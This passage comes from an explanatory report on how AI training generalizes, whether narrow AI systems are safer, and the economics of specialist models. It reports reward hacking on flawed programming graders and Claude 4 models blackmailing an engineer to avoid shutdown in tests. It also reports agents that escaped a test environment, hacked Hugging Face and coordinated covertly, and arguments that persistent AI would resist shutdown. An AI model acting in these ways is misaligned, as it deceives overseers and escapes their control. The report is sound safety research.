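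They therefore tried a KL penalty that applies only under the default prompt. Training can then change the model freely under the training prompt but is penalised for changing its behaviour under the default one. When they taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on programming tests under "You are a helpful assistant", it cheated about 69 per cent of the time under that prompt and under others. With the penalty, it cheated 74 per cent of the time under the training prompt and 11 per cent under the rest. The penalty largely confined the cheating to the training prompt, which would be dangerous if the company tested the assistant only under other prompts. It also made deliberately planted triggers more precise, so models misbehaved less often when the trigger was absent.

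The penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model's own test ran without an error, even if the test checked nothing. After ordinary training, 42 to 55 per cent of answers exploited this flaw, depending on the prompt. The rate was 54 per cent under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt, including the one used in training. With inoculation prompting, it was 23 to 45 per cent.

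Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, so if the penalty makes an exploit unlikely, the model seldom discovers it. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the training examples demonstrated the cheating. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also prevented cheating, but it prevented most of the improvement in programming too. Average accuracy was about 40 per cent before training, 44 per cent with the new penalty and 40 per cent with the ordinary one. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that the new penalty stops cheating is much stronger than the evidence that it preserves learning. Even so, this result is the most relevant to the Python company, whose assistant would also learn from automatic tests.

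### When the training data are harmless

All these defences addressed training data or rewards that encouraged bad behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that examples of good behaviour can also cause harm if a model applies that behaviour in the wrong context. They fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 examples of behaviour that was appropriate in its context, such as choosing farm animals by sex or keeping research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models similar questions about people, such as whom to hire or what to do with an app's user data.

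After training on animal breeding, the models gave misaligned answers to 29 to 51 per cent of questions about gender equality, up from at most 3.4 per cent before. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4 per cent to 12 to 31 per cent. The researchers wrote the test questions to be difficult and to resemble the training data, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably much lower. But rewording the questions reduced the effect without eliminating it.

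The eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment would have missed the problem, since none of these models gave misaligned answers to them more than 2 per cent of the time. A filter for harmful training examples would also have missed it, because the examples were harmless.

Mixing in general safety data did not reliably help, even with four times as many safety examples as training examples. Adding 50 good examples about privacy, however, brought privacy violations back to the original rate. To choose the right 50 examples, a developer has to know in advance in which context the model will misbehave. The need for such targeted examples is a serious limitation for the defence that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. That defence selects data to which broadly misaligned models assign low probability, and there is no reason to expect it to select examples about app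 users' data.

Bakman and colleagues trace bad generalization to similarities in how the model represents different questions. When it represents two kinds of question similarly, fine-tuning on one shifts the internal activity for both in the same direction, which activates the learned behaviour in both. Useful generalization works the same way. A model that has learned to fix one kind of bug applies the method to similar bugs.

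### Safety training also has to generalize

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to generalize beyond the training examples. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to teaching an image classifier to recognise forks. Most tests are like showing it a new fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to "running the world" is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table. If developers blocked all behavioural generalization, a model would have learned nothing about how to act in such cases.

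Anthropic encountered this problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all their safety training consisted of conversations, but when Anthropic tested them as agents in fictional workplaces, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of correcting this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

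| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15 |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1 |
| A user with an ethical dilemma gets advice | 3 million | about 1 |

The model improved surprisingly little when trained on examples that closely resembled the test and always showed the AI behaving well. It improved far more when the examples also explained why the AI was declining to do something unethical.

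The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar scenarios, even though the assistant in the advice data took no actions and faced no dilemma of its own. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

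In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail, and further reinforcement learning did not undo this improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy later studied the same effect in toy models and found that training on the reason for a behaviour can make the behaviour spread further than training on examples alone.

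These results favour letting good behaviour generalize broadly. A KL penalty that kept a model unchanged outside advice conversations would probably have stopped the lesson from carrying over to its behaviour as an agent. But Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also can't rule out misbehaviour in scenarios they did not test.

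Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports experiments in which researchers trained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and the final training. The documents about misaligned AIs changed the model's behaviour in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. The kind of document made little difference on realistic tests of conversations and agents. The two companies used different documents and models, so it isn't clear why only Anthropic's training had a lasting effect.

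Anthropic's own researchers are also cautious. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some training generalizes remarkably far, but who found this by trying many datasets, several of which did much worse. Lindsey describes the usual result, so his account is a better guide to what a developer should expect from a new dataset.

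### Does capability outrun alignment?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that this difficulty gets worse as systems improve. A system's mistaken beliefs and methods get corrected because they lead to failures. If it misunderstands chemistry, its experiments fail. Ways of reasoning that work in chemistry will often work in engineering too, so once a system becomes good at reasoning, its competence should spread to many new domains. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, because a system with the wrong goals can still predict the world accurately and succeed in its plans.

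Soares's main example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants. Human intelligence was general enough to reach the Moon, but people did not acquire a general desire for descendants, and many use contraception. He expected an AI system's capabilities to generalize suddenly in a similar way, while any good behaviour its developers had trained would fail to generalize with them.

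Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison between evolution and AI training is misleading. Evolution selected genes, which only set up how the brain learns, and people then learned their skills and values during their lives. Human capability grew quickly when culture let each generation build on the last. Developers, by contrast, train a model's behaviour directly and can keep doing so as its abilities grow.

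Beren Millidge went further in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). He argued that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that the text models learn from contains much about what people value. A model could therefore understand human values well before it could do anything very dangerous. The obvious objection is that understanding what people want is different from acting on it, since a swindler also needs to know what his victims value.

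Experiments so far support parts of both positions. In CoinRun, the skill carried over to new levels but the intended goal did not, as Soares would predict. But tendencies can also spread very far, as emergent misalignment and Anthropic's advice data show. The main questions are whether developers can make the right tendencies spread, and whether those tendencies would keep up if ability grew suddenly. None of these experiments involved sudden growth in ability.

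### No room for mistakes

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason why even good experimental results may not be enough. Developers can train and test a system only in situations where misbehaviour would be tolerable. They most need to know whether it would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control, but they can't safely test that directly, and if they are wrong they may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

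Carlsmith does not think this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had an easy chance to. In addition, a system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and good behavior in the first of these would be some evidence that it will behave well in the next.

But AI is harder to judge than a friend for several reasons. People may not recognise bad behaviour even in a safe test, and may accidentally reward it. They may be unable to produce the behaviour they want, or lack examples of situations that do not exist yet. The system might deliberately behave well during tests, and nobody can reliably read its reasoning from its internal activity. As systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe, because a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous on any ordinary computer.

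However, AI systems are far easier to study than people. Researchers can test the same model in a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training affects the results. The studies in this section are early examples of this work, and they have already shown that the effects of training can be hard to see in ordinary tests, as with the models that became unfair about hiring after learning about livestock.

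### Selective control or general restriction?

Selective control is more realistic than trying to stop behavioural generalization altogether, chiefly because a developer can use it after safety training. Anthropic wanted the model to apply lessons from conversations when acting as an agent, so restricting all generalization during safety training would have been harmful. The Python company, which fine-tunes the finished model, wants to teach it new coding habits without changing the rest of its behaviour. A modest amount of general data or a penalty under the default prompt can achieve much of this.

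This order of work protects good behaviour only if the original model has it. If that model would deceive its users in some untested situation, penalizing departures from it preserves the deception too. The company therefore depends on broad generalization that its supplier achieved earlier, and neither can yet reliably predict how broadly a model will generalize a given lesson.

The company can at least test the assistant under the prompts its customers will use, including when it works as an agent, and on questions that resemble its training data but call for different behaviour. It should repeat these tests after every round of training. Where a failure would be too dangerous to risk in a test, the company would be relying on the kind of generalization that Carlsmith describes. It would be safer to deny the assistant the access that makes such a failure possible.

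## Would narrow systems be safe, alone and in combination?

The main reason to expect narrow systems to be safer is that developers can try to make sure a system lacks the skills to do much damage, even when nobody can predict how it would behave in a dangerous situation. This argument is most convincing when the risk is loss of control.

A system would need many abilities at once to take power from people and keep it, probably including the ability to break into computers, acquire money, deceive people and anticipate how they would try to stop it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the conditions for such a disaster, following an argument by Carlsmith. Some AI systems must match or surpass people at many important tasks and know that they are AI systems. They must also develop goals that conflict with human goals, seek power to achieve them, and succeed.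 AlphaFold can do only one kind of important task, so it could not take over even if it acquired the wrong goal.

*The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of a machine that pursues a goal. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, plans far ahead, and changes its plan as soon as something gets in the way. These traits would be alarming in a general system, but Stockfish can only choose chess moves.

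Narrow systems should also be easier to test, because there are fewer kinds of situation to cover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of less capable systems. He suggests making systems as specialised as possible, even those that plan and act. But a specialised system may not stay specialised if it can learn from what people show it, so developers may also have to limit how much its inputs improve its abilities.

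Finally, nobody can misuse a skill that a system doesn't have. Narrowness can therefore reduce the risks of loss of control, surprising behaviour in untested subjects, and misuse that needs skills from outside the domain. It doesn't reduce the harm people can do with the system's skill within the domain.

### Harm within one domain

In 2022, researchers changed the objective of a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them, and they withheld the operational details because they meant the study as a warning.

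Since nobody tested the molecules, the study is evidence of how easily people can redirect such a tool, not of how poisonous the molecules were. Anyone who wanted to use one of them as a weapon would still have to make it, which takes materials, equipment and skill. But the model was already very narrow, with no plans of its own and no knowledge of people, and narrowing it further would not have helped. Removing what it had learned about toxicity would have made it worse at designing safe drugs.

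Biological design tools raise similar concerns. These models, often trained on protein or DNA sequences, can predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that scientists have already used AI to design viruses that attack drug-resistant bacteria. This could be very useful in medicine, but it also shows that AI can help people design viruses.

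Few of these tools have the protections that companies put around general chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools was therefore both risky and freely available. Some overlap was inevitable, because accessibility counted towards a tool's potential for misuse.

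Making a toxic molecule or a virus takes laboratory work, which gives people a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request. Automated hacking has no such step, because a program that finds a flaw in another computer's software can exploit it immediately.

Autonomous weapons can do harm with even less breadth. A drone that can only recognise vehicles and fly into them is very narrow, but it can kill people by mistaking an ambulance for a tank. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense has intensified a debate about whether armed forces should use large language models in lethal autonomous weapons. Keeping language models out of weapons would not remove this danger, since a weapon can select and attack targets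 without one.

### Comprehensive AI Services

People want AI to do far more than any one narrow system can. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that many bounded systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, could together provide everything people might want from a general agent. Each service performs one kind of task with limited time and resources, such as translating a text or checking the design of a spacecraft. Some services develop new ones. If no existing system can do a job, they work out what the client wants, suggest designs, build a system, test it and later upgrade it. Together, the services could eventually do any task without a single agent running everything.

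Drexler's main safety argument is that a narrow goal can lead to unlimited ambitions only when it concerns the indefinite future. He recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess might turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Google's translation system, however, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so acquiring resources for later would be wasted effort. Drexler argues that developers who optimise a service for speed and quality would tend to remove such activity.

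Drexler also separates development from use. A released service doesn't rewrite itself, so customers get the same system that the testers approved. Developers can also have some services criticise the work of others. The critics might collude with the services they check, but Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge, abilities and roles.

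A service in this sense has a narrow task but can draw on knowledge of almost any subject. Drexler thinks a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. His proposal therefore avoids the difficulty of training a strong specialist without broad data, but it loses the protection that missing knowledge provides. To be safe, the system must have learned the bounded goal its developers intended. The CoinRun and insecure-code experiments give reason to doubt that it will, because in both, training on a limited task produced tendencies the task did not require.

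Drexler doesn't claim that services would be safe in all circumstances. Criminals could use them, and companies could use them to make addictive products. Interacting services might begin to behave like a single agent that nobody designed. Anyone with access to good enough development services could also use them to build a dangerous general agent, and Drexler expects that someone will do so unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people would have powerful services to help contain it.

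### Would the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the proposal at length with Drexler and published his objections in January 2019 as *Comments on CAIS*. He summarized them as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Writing Ngo's own essay was an example of a task that is hard to divide between services. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Many jobs also use the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system, which could then learn new tasks quickly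 without retraining.

He also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep one. It might then combine its AI services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Even if the services remained separate, something would have to choose and combine them for each new job. This overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, so it would be much like the general agent the services were supposed to replace.

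Drexler agreed that a system maximising shareholder value would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than those people usually discuss. But he saw little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions. A trading program has to act faster than a person can, whereas a company choosing a strategy usually has time to compare advice from several AI systems. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services. If so, they disagree mainly about how much dividing the work reduces performance. Ngo accepted that services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman general agent, and that a collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

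In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out another problem with the proposal. It had not anticipated foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In his illustration, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1 trillion with a general model. Developers would still make specialised versions because these are cheaper to run, but most would be modifications of a few general models.

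This weakens Drexler's argument about collusion, which relies on differences between systems. If a service and its critic come from the same foundation model, they may share a flaw that makes the critic miss the service's mistakes. Barnett adds that having only a few developers of foundation models would make the industry easier to control, which might roughly make up for the shared flaws.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI has developed much as he expected, with leading systems combining several components and many agents carrying out assigned tasks instead of pursuing their own goals. This fairly describes how companies divide the work, but the components that do the most important work are now usually general models. The division therefore comes from instructions and software, and companies can easily change it.

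### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to advice are likely to lose out to systems that act, because agents are faster and can become more intelligent.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, and the AI's part of the work becomes s times faster, then

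overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose an AI and the person who approves its trades each account for half the time a trade takes. Making the AI ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the AI can make it more than twice as fast. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

The person may also stop contributing. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, mistakes by the human partner, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

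Gwern argues that a system learns more when it can choose its data and how to use its computation. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of a thousand tests, while always testing the midpoint of the remaining range takes only ten. For some simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

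Being able to choose its own actions helps a system even more when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a fixed record of such movements contains almost nothing to learn from. A system that can try its best movement, see what happens and adjust has a much better chance of learning. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after it practised against itself.

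*Tools want to become agents* offers a further argument, which it describes as somewhat weaker. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge of some of the work.

The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 supports the argument about speed. Companies have invested heavily in agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they did so because it makes business sense and users want agents. Programming was an obvious place to start, because an agent can write code, run it and correct it many times while a person is still reading the first version.

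But scientific tools such as AlphaFold and GraphCast still only make predictions. A likely reason is that a biologist who spends an hour reading a prediction hardly delays an experiment that takes weeks. If so, the AI-enabled autonomous laboratories that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes could remove this protection by speeding up experiments until the biologist becomes the slow step.

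The evidence about intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text that they did not choose. Their later improvements in programming relied heavily on reinforcement learning, as Gwern would expect, but a developer can run this training in a closed environment and then release the model only to answer questions. AlphaGo chose its own data through self-play, yet it remained confined to Go. Gwern's argument about learning therefore shows that agency is useful in training, but not that the finished system must act in the world or become general.

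### Combining narrow systems

A narrow tool can become part of an agent without changing. A general model with access to a protein-design tool can send it a question and use the answer in its next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research agents that review literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. Someone can still misuse a skill the model lacks if the model can get it from another program. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had a similar weakness, since they could use dangerous facts that someone put in the prompt.

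Combining tools also makes testing harder. A company with 20 tools can test each one, and perhaps all 190 pairs, but 20 tools can form more than a million combinations of two or more. Most combinations will be useless or harmless, but nobody can confirm this by testing the tools separately.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider whether general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that are individually limited. They call this "patchwork AGI", where AGI means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. Their example is a financial report:

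1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

None of the four agents could have produced the report by itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect such arrangements to spread because using the most capable model for every task is too expensive, and cheaper specialists are often good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find one another and pass on work. A network might become general gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks. It might not need a central organiser, since agents could find partners or buy skills from each other. It could also hire people for jobs it couldn't do, such as physical work,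 while setting the objectives itself.

If a network of narrow systems became generally capable, people might not notice. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a network has no release date and may have no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

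The example is less worrying for truly narrow systems, because Agent A needs broad ability to understand the request, divide it sensibly and judge the results. If someone connects Stockfish to a weather model, the pair still can't write a contract. A company of human specialists can do far more than any one employee, but each employee already has general intelligence. A network of strictly narrow tools therefore probably needs a person or a general model to direct it. A rule that limited only the narrow tools would miss this director, which provides most of the network's breadth.

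An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can also work together when their developer tries to keep them apart. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, then broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The institute's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that the agents had been isolated from one another but coordinated through unauthorised message boards.

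These were powerful agents from one company, not the varied, bounded services Drexler had in mind, so the incident does not refute his argument about collusion. But it is a strong reason not to assume that systems will stay separate just because their developer intended them to.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection. Agents would trade services in a closed market, away from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check the agents' outputs before those outputs had any effect outside the market. Other layers would cover monitoring, regulation and the safety of each agent. The layers make up for one another's weaknesses only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Agents and monitors built on the same foundation model might fail together. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal have the same problem.

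### Does ability bring goals?

Drexler's services and Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI are both based on the assumption that a system can understand a great deal without pursuing goals of its own. MIRI thinks this assumption will fail for sufficiently capable systems, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-directed behavior.

Plans keep going wrong in a complicated world, so to finish a long project, a system needs the skill to find ways around obstacles and a tendency to keep using that skill until the project is done. The system only has to keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular result, and MIRI does not claim that this requires human-like desires. People who try to shut the system down or change its goal make that result less likely, so the persistence that makes the system useful would also lead it to resist them.

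*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* applies a similar argument to original scientific research. An AI doing the equivalent of years of human work would have many chances to take an irreversible, catastrophic action. Its developers would have trained it by rewarding behaviour, a method the essay considers too imprecise to give it the goals they intended.

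Drexler accepts that systems that persistently pursued unlimited goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. But he thinks that whether a system has such goals depends on how people design it and what tasks they give it. Self-preservation underlies everything else animals do because they evolved to survive, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, and survival is not part of the training objective. Such a model can reason about goals without having a lasting goal itself.

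He also argues that long projects don't need a single agent to pursue them. When people built Moon-bound spacecraft, planning teams proposed options, managers chose between them, separate units did limited jobs, and others monitored the results and revised the plan. AI systems could fill many of these roles without any of them pursuing the mission from beginning to end.

This arrangement is plausible when there is time to consult people about changes to the plan. It is harder to maintain when a project runs into problems every few minutes, because each consultation causes the delay that Gwern describes. If a company lets one AI system revise the plan by itself until the project succeeds, that system will need the persistence that worries MIRI, however limited the services beneath it are.

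But persistence does not make every system dangerous. Stockfish is persistent but harmless because it represents nothing beyond the chessboard and cannot act outside it. Narrow knowledge and narrow powers to act therefore protect people even from a system that pursues a goal relentlessly. Giving a system a narrow job protects people much less if the system has broad knowledge, as the Python assistant does.

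## What would narrowness cost economically?

The Python company could rent a general model instead of building a narrow assistant, and many companies would find that cheaper because the developer has already paid to train the model and can spread the cost over millions of customers. A general model can also handle requests that nobody planned for, such as a request for a program that reads a file format from the 1980s. It can also do jobs that involve several subjects. For example, to deal with a complaint about refunds, it can read the customer's email, look up the tax rule, correct the program and draft a reply. A company that relied on specialist models would need several of them and some way to pass work between them.

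In Barnett's example, one adaptable model automates ten tasks far more cheaply than separate systems do. Economists call such savings "economies of scope". General models achieve them because different subjects require many of the same skills, such as English, arithmetic and basic reasoning.

### When are specialists cheaper?

Suppose a general model costs G to build and c per query to run. Each specialist covers one domain and costs F to build and s per query to run. If there are n domains and customers send Q queries in all, specialists are cheaper when

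nF + sQ < G + cQ,

which is the same as

n < (G + (c − s)Q) / F.

If G is $1 billion and F is $20 million, the break-even point on building costs alone is 50 domains. Specialists are often smaller and so cheaper to run, which raises the break-even point. The table uses assumed query costs of 1 cent on the general model and 0.1 cents on a specialist.

| Total queries | Saved on running costs | Break-even number of domains |
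|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50 |
| 10 billion | $90 million | about 55 |
| 100 billion | $900 million | 95 |
| 1 trillion | $9 billion | 500 |

The formula assumes that both kinds of system work equally well, that every query belongs to one of the domains, and that combining specialists costs nothing. Suppose 5 per cent of 100 billion queries fall outside every domain and go unanswered, and each of these costs the customer 5 cents. That adds $250 million to the cost of specialists and lowers the break-even point from 95 domains to about 82. If the specialists also get an extra 1 per cent of all queries wrong, at 10 cents a mistake, the break-even point falls to about 77. Engineers also have to write the software that passes work between specialists, and test it again whenever a specialist changes.

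The cost of building a specialised model depends on whether someone has already paid to train a general one. Most specialised language models start from a general model, so their developers get the groundwork cheaply or free. If nobody were allowed to train general models, each developer would have to pay for that groundwork or share it in some other way. Today's prices therefore understate what many specialised models would cost in a world with only narrow AI.

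### Specialists in practice

A company that rents a general model doesn't pay G directly, so whether a specialist is worth building depends mainly on how many queries the company has. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) compared the two at Walmart by sorting survey responses into 16 topics. They estimated that labelling the examples for a specialist would cost about $11,000. GPT-3.5 needed no labelled examples and sorted 10,000 responses for $16. Even if the specialist then ran for free, it would have to sort almost seven million responses to recover the labelling cost.

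The specialist's accuracy was 96 per cent, against at most 83 per cent for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. The best arrangement used the specialist for the items it classified with high confidence and GPT-3.5 for the rest. This raised accuracy to 97.5 per cent and cost 4.4 per cent as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone.

At low volumes, a narrow system can save very little money. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 medical cases a year at $72 for a small specialised system and $110 to $128 for two leading general models. The difference is at most $56 a year, which is unlikely to make a hospital change supplier.

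Agents are a more promising use for small models because one task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them simple. In the position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), NVIDIA researchers argue that small models, fine-tuned where necessary, should handle most of these calls. They report that running a model with 7 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could take over 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the calls in three open-source agents. They judged these percentages from what each agent does, without replacing any calls. NVIDIA has an interest in the conclusion because it develops small models and sells the chips that companies would need to run them.

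The paper concedes that large providers may have an advantage of scale. A general model can serve whoever is online, while a specialist's computers may stand idle for much of the day and still need maintenance. The paper says "the jury is still out" on whether this cancels the savings.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the idea on a working home-automation system. The system uses language models to work out what a person wants, choose a type of action, operate devices, plan automations and write the code for them. On four of the five tasks, there was no statistically significant difference between the best local model and Claude Sonnet 5. On writing code, the local model succeeded in 80 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them.

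They then ran the whole system in a real home. After leaving out three cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the models, they got these results:

| Who does the work | Tasks completed | Paid to the outside provider |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet does everything | 39 of 43 | $2.47 |
| Sonnet plans and writes code; local models do the rest | 39 of 43 | $0.70 |
| Local models do everything | 35 of 43 | $0 |

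The costs exclude the local computer and its electricity, so the real saving is smaller. Choosing the wrong small model could also be expensive. When people asked for a device the home didn't have, one small model operated a different one 87 per cent of the time.

Long tasks can reverse the advantage of a cheap model. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, point out that an agent has to get every step right and that failed attempts still use energy. If a model gets each step right with probability p, a task of k steps takes 1/p^k attempts on average. Suppose a small model is right 95 per cent of the time and a large one 99 per cent, but the large one uses ten times as much energy per step. They use the same energy per completed task when

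(0.99 / 0.95)^k = 10,

which gives a k of about 56. The small model is more efficient on shorter tasks and the large one on longer tasks.

Siraj and Barbati measured the energy 15 models used per completed task on two artificial tasks. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion weights used a tenth as much as one with 27 billion, but at 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. The calculation assumes that an agent can try again after failing, which it can't simply do after an error such as sending a customer the wrong refund.

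These results favour small models, but a small model isn't necessarily narrow. The local models in the home-automation test were small general models, not specialised for the house. Some of the cheapest models for medicine are also small and general. *From Small to Large* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna cost ten times as much per correct answer as DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller general model, for one extra percentage point of accuracy. A company can get much of the saving without giving up breadth, so market pressure towards smaller models won't necessarily produce narrow ones.

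### What businesses pay for

Small firms used to buy mainly specialised AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) analyses the payments of 4.6 million of the bank's customers from 2019 to 2025. In the early years, firms that paid for AI mostly bought marketing tools. By 2025 generative AI, which includes general chatbots, was the largest category. Typical spending had fallen from about $80 a month in 2022 to about $30, largely because newcomers chose subscriptions costing $20 to $30. Firms may have kept their specialised tools, since the share paying for three or more services rose from under 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

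In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of technology chiefs at larger companies by the investment firm a16z, 78 per cent used OpenAI's models in working products and 44 per cent used Anthropic's. Specialised models have a much smaller share. Brainpool's *Specialised AI Statistics 2026* reports that the research firm Gartner expected them to account for $1.1 billion of the $14.2 billion that customers would spend on generative models in 2025, with spending on specialised models growing about twice as fast. These figures are only a rough guide, because Brainpool is a vendor repeating another company's forecast.

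Usage data may miss many small specialized models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models. They found that models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from Mozilla.ai, questions this finding. One problem is that a company running a small model on its own computers has no reason to use OpenRouter.

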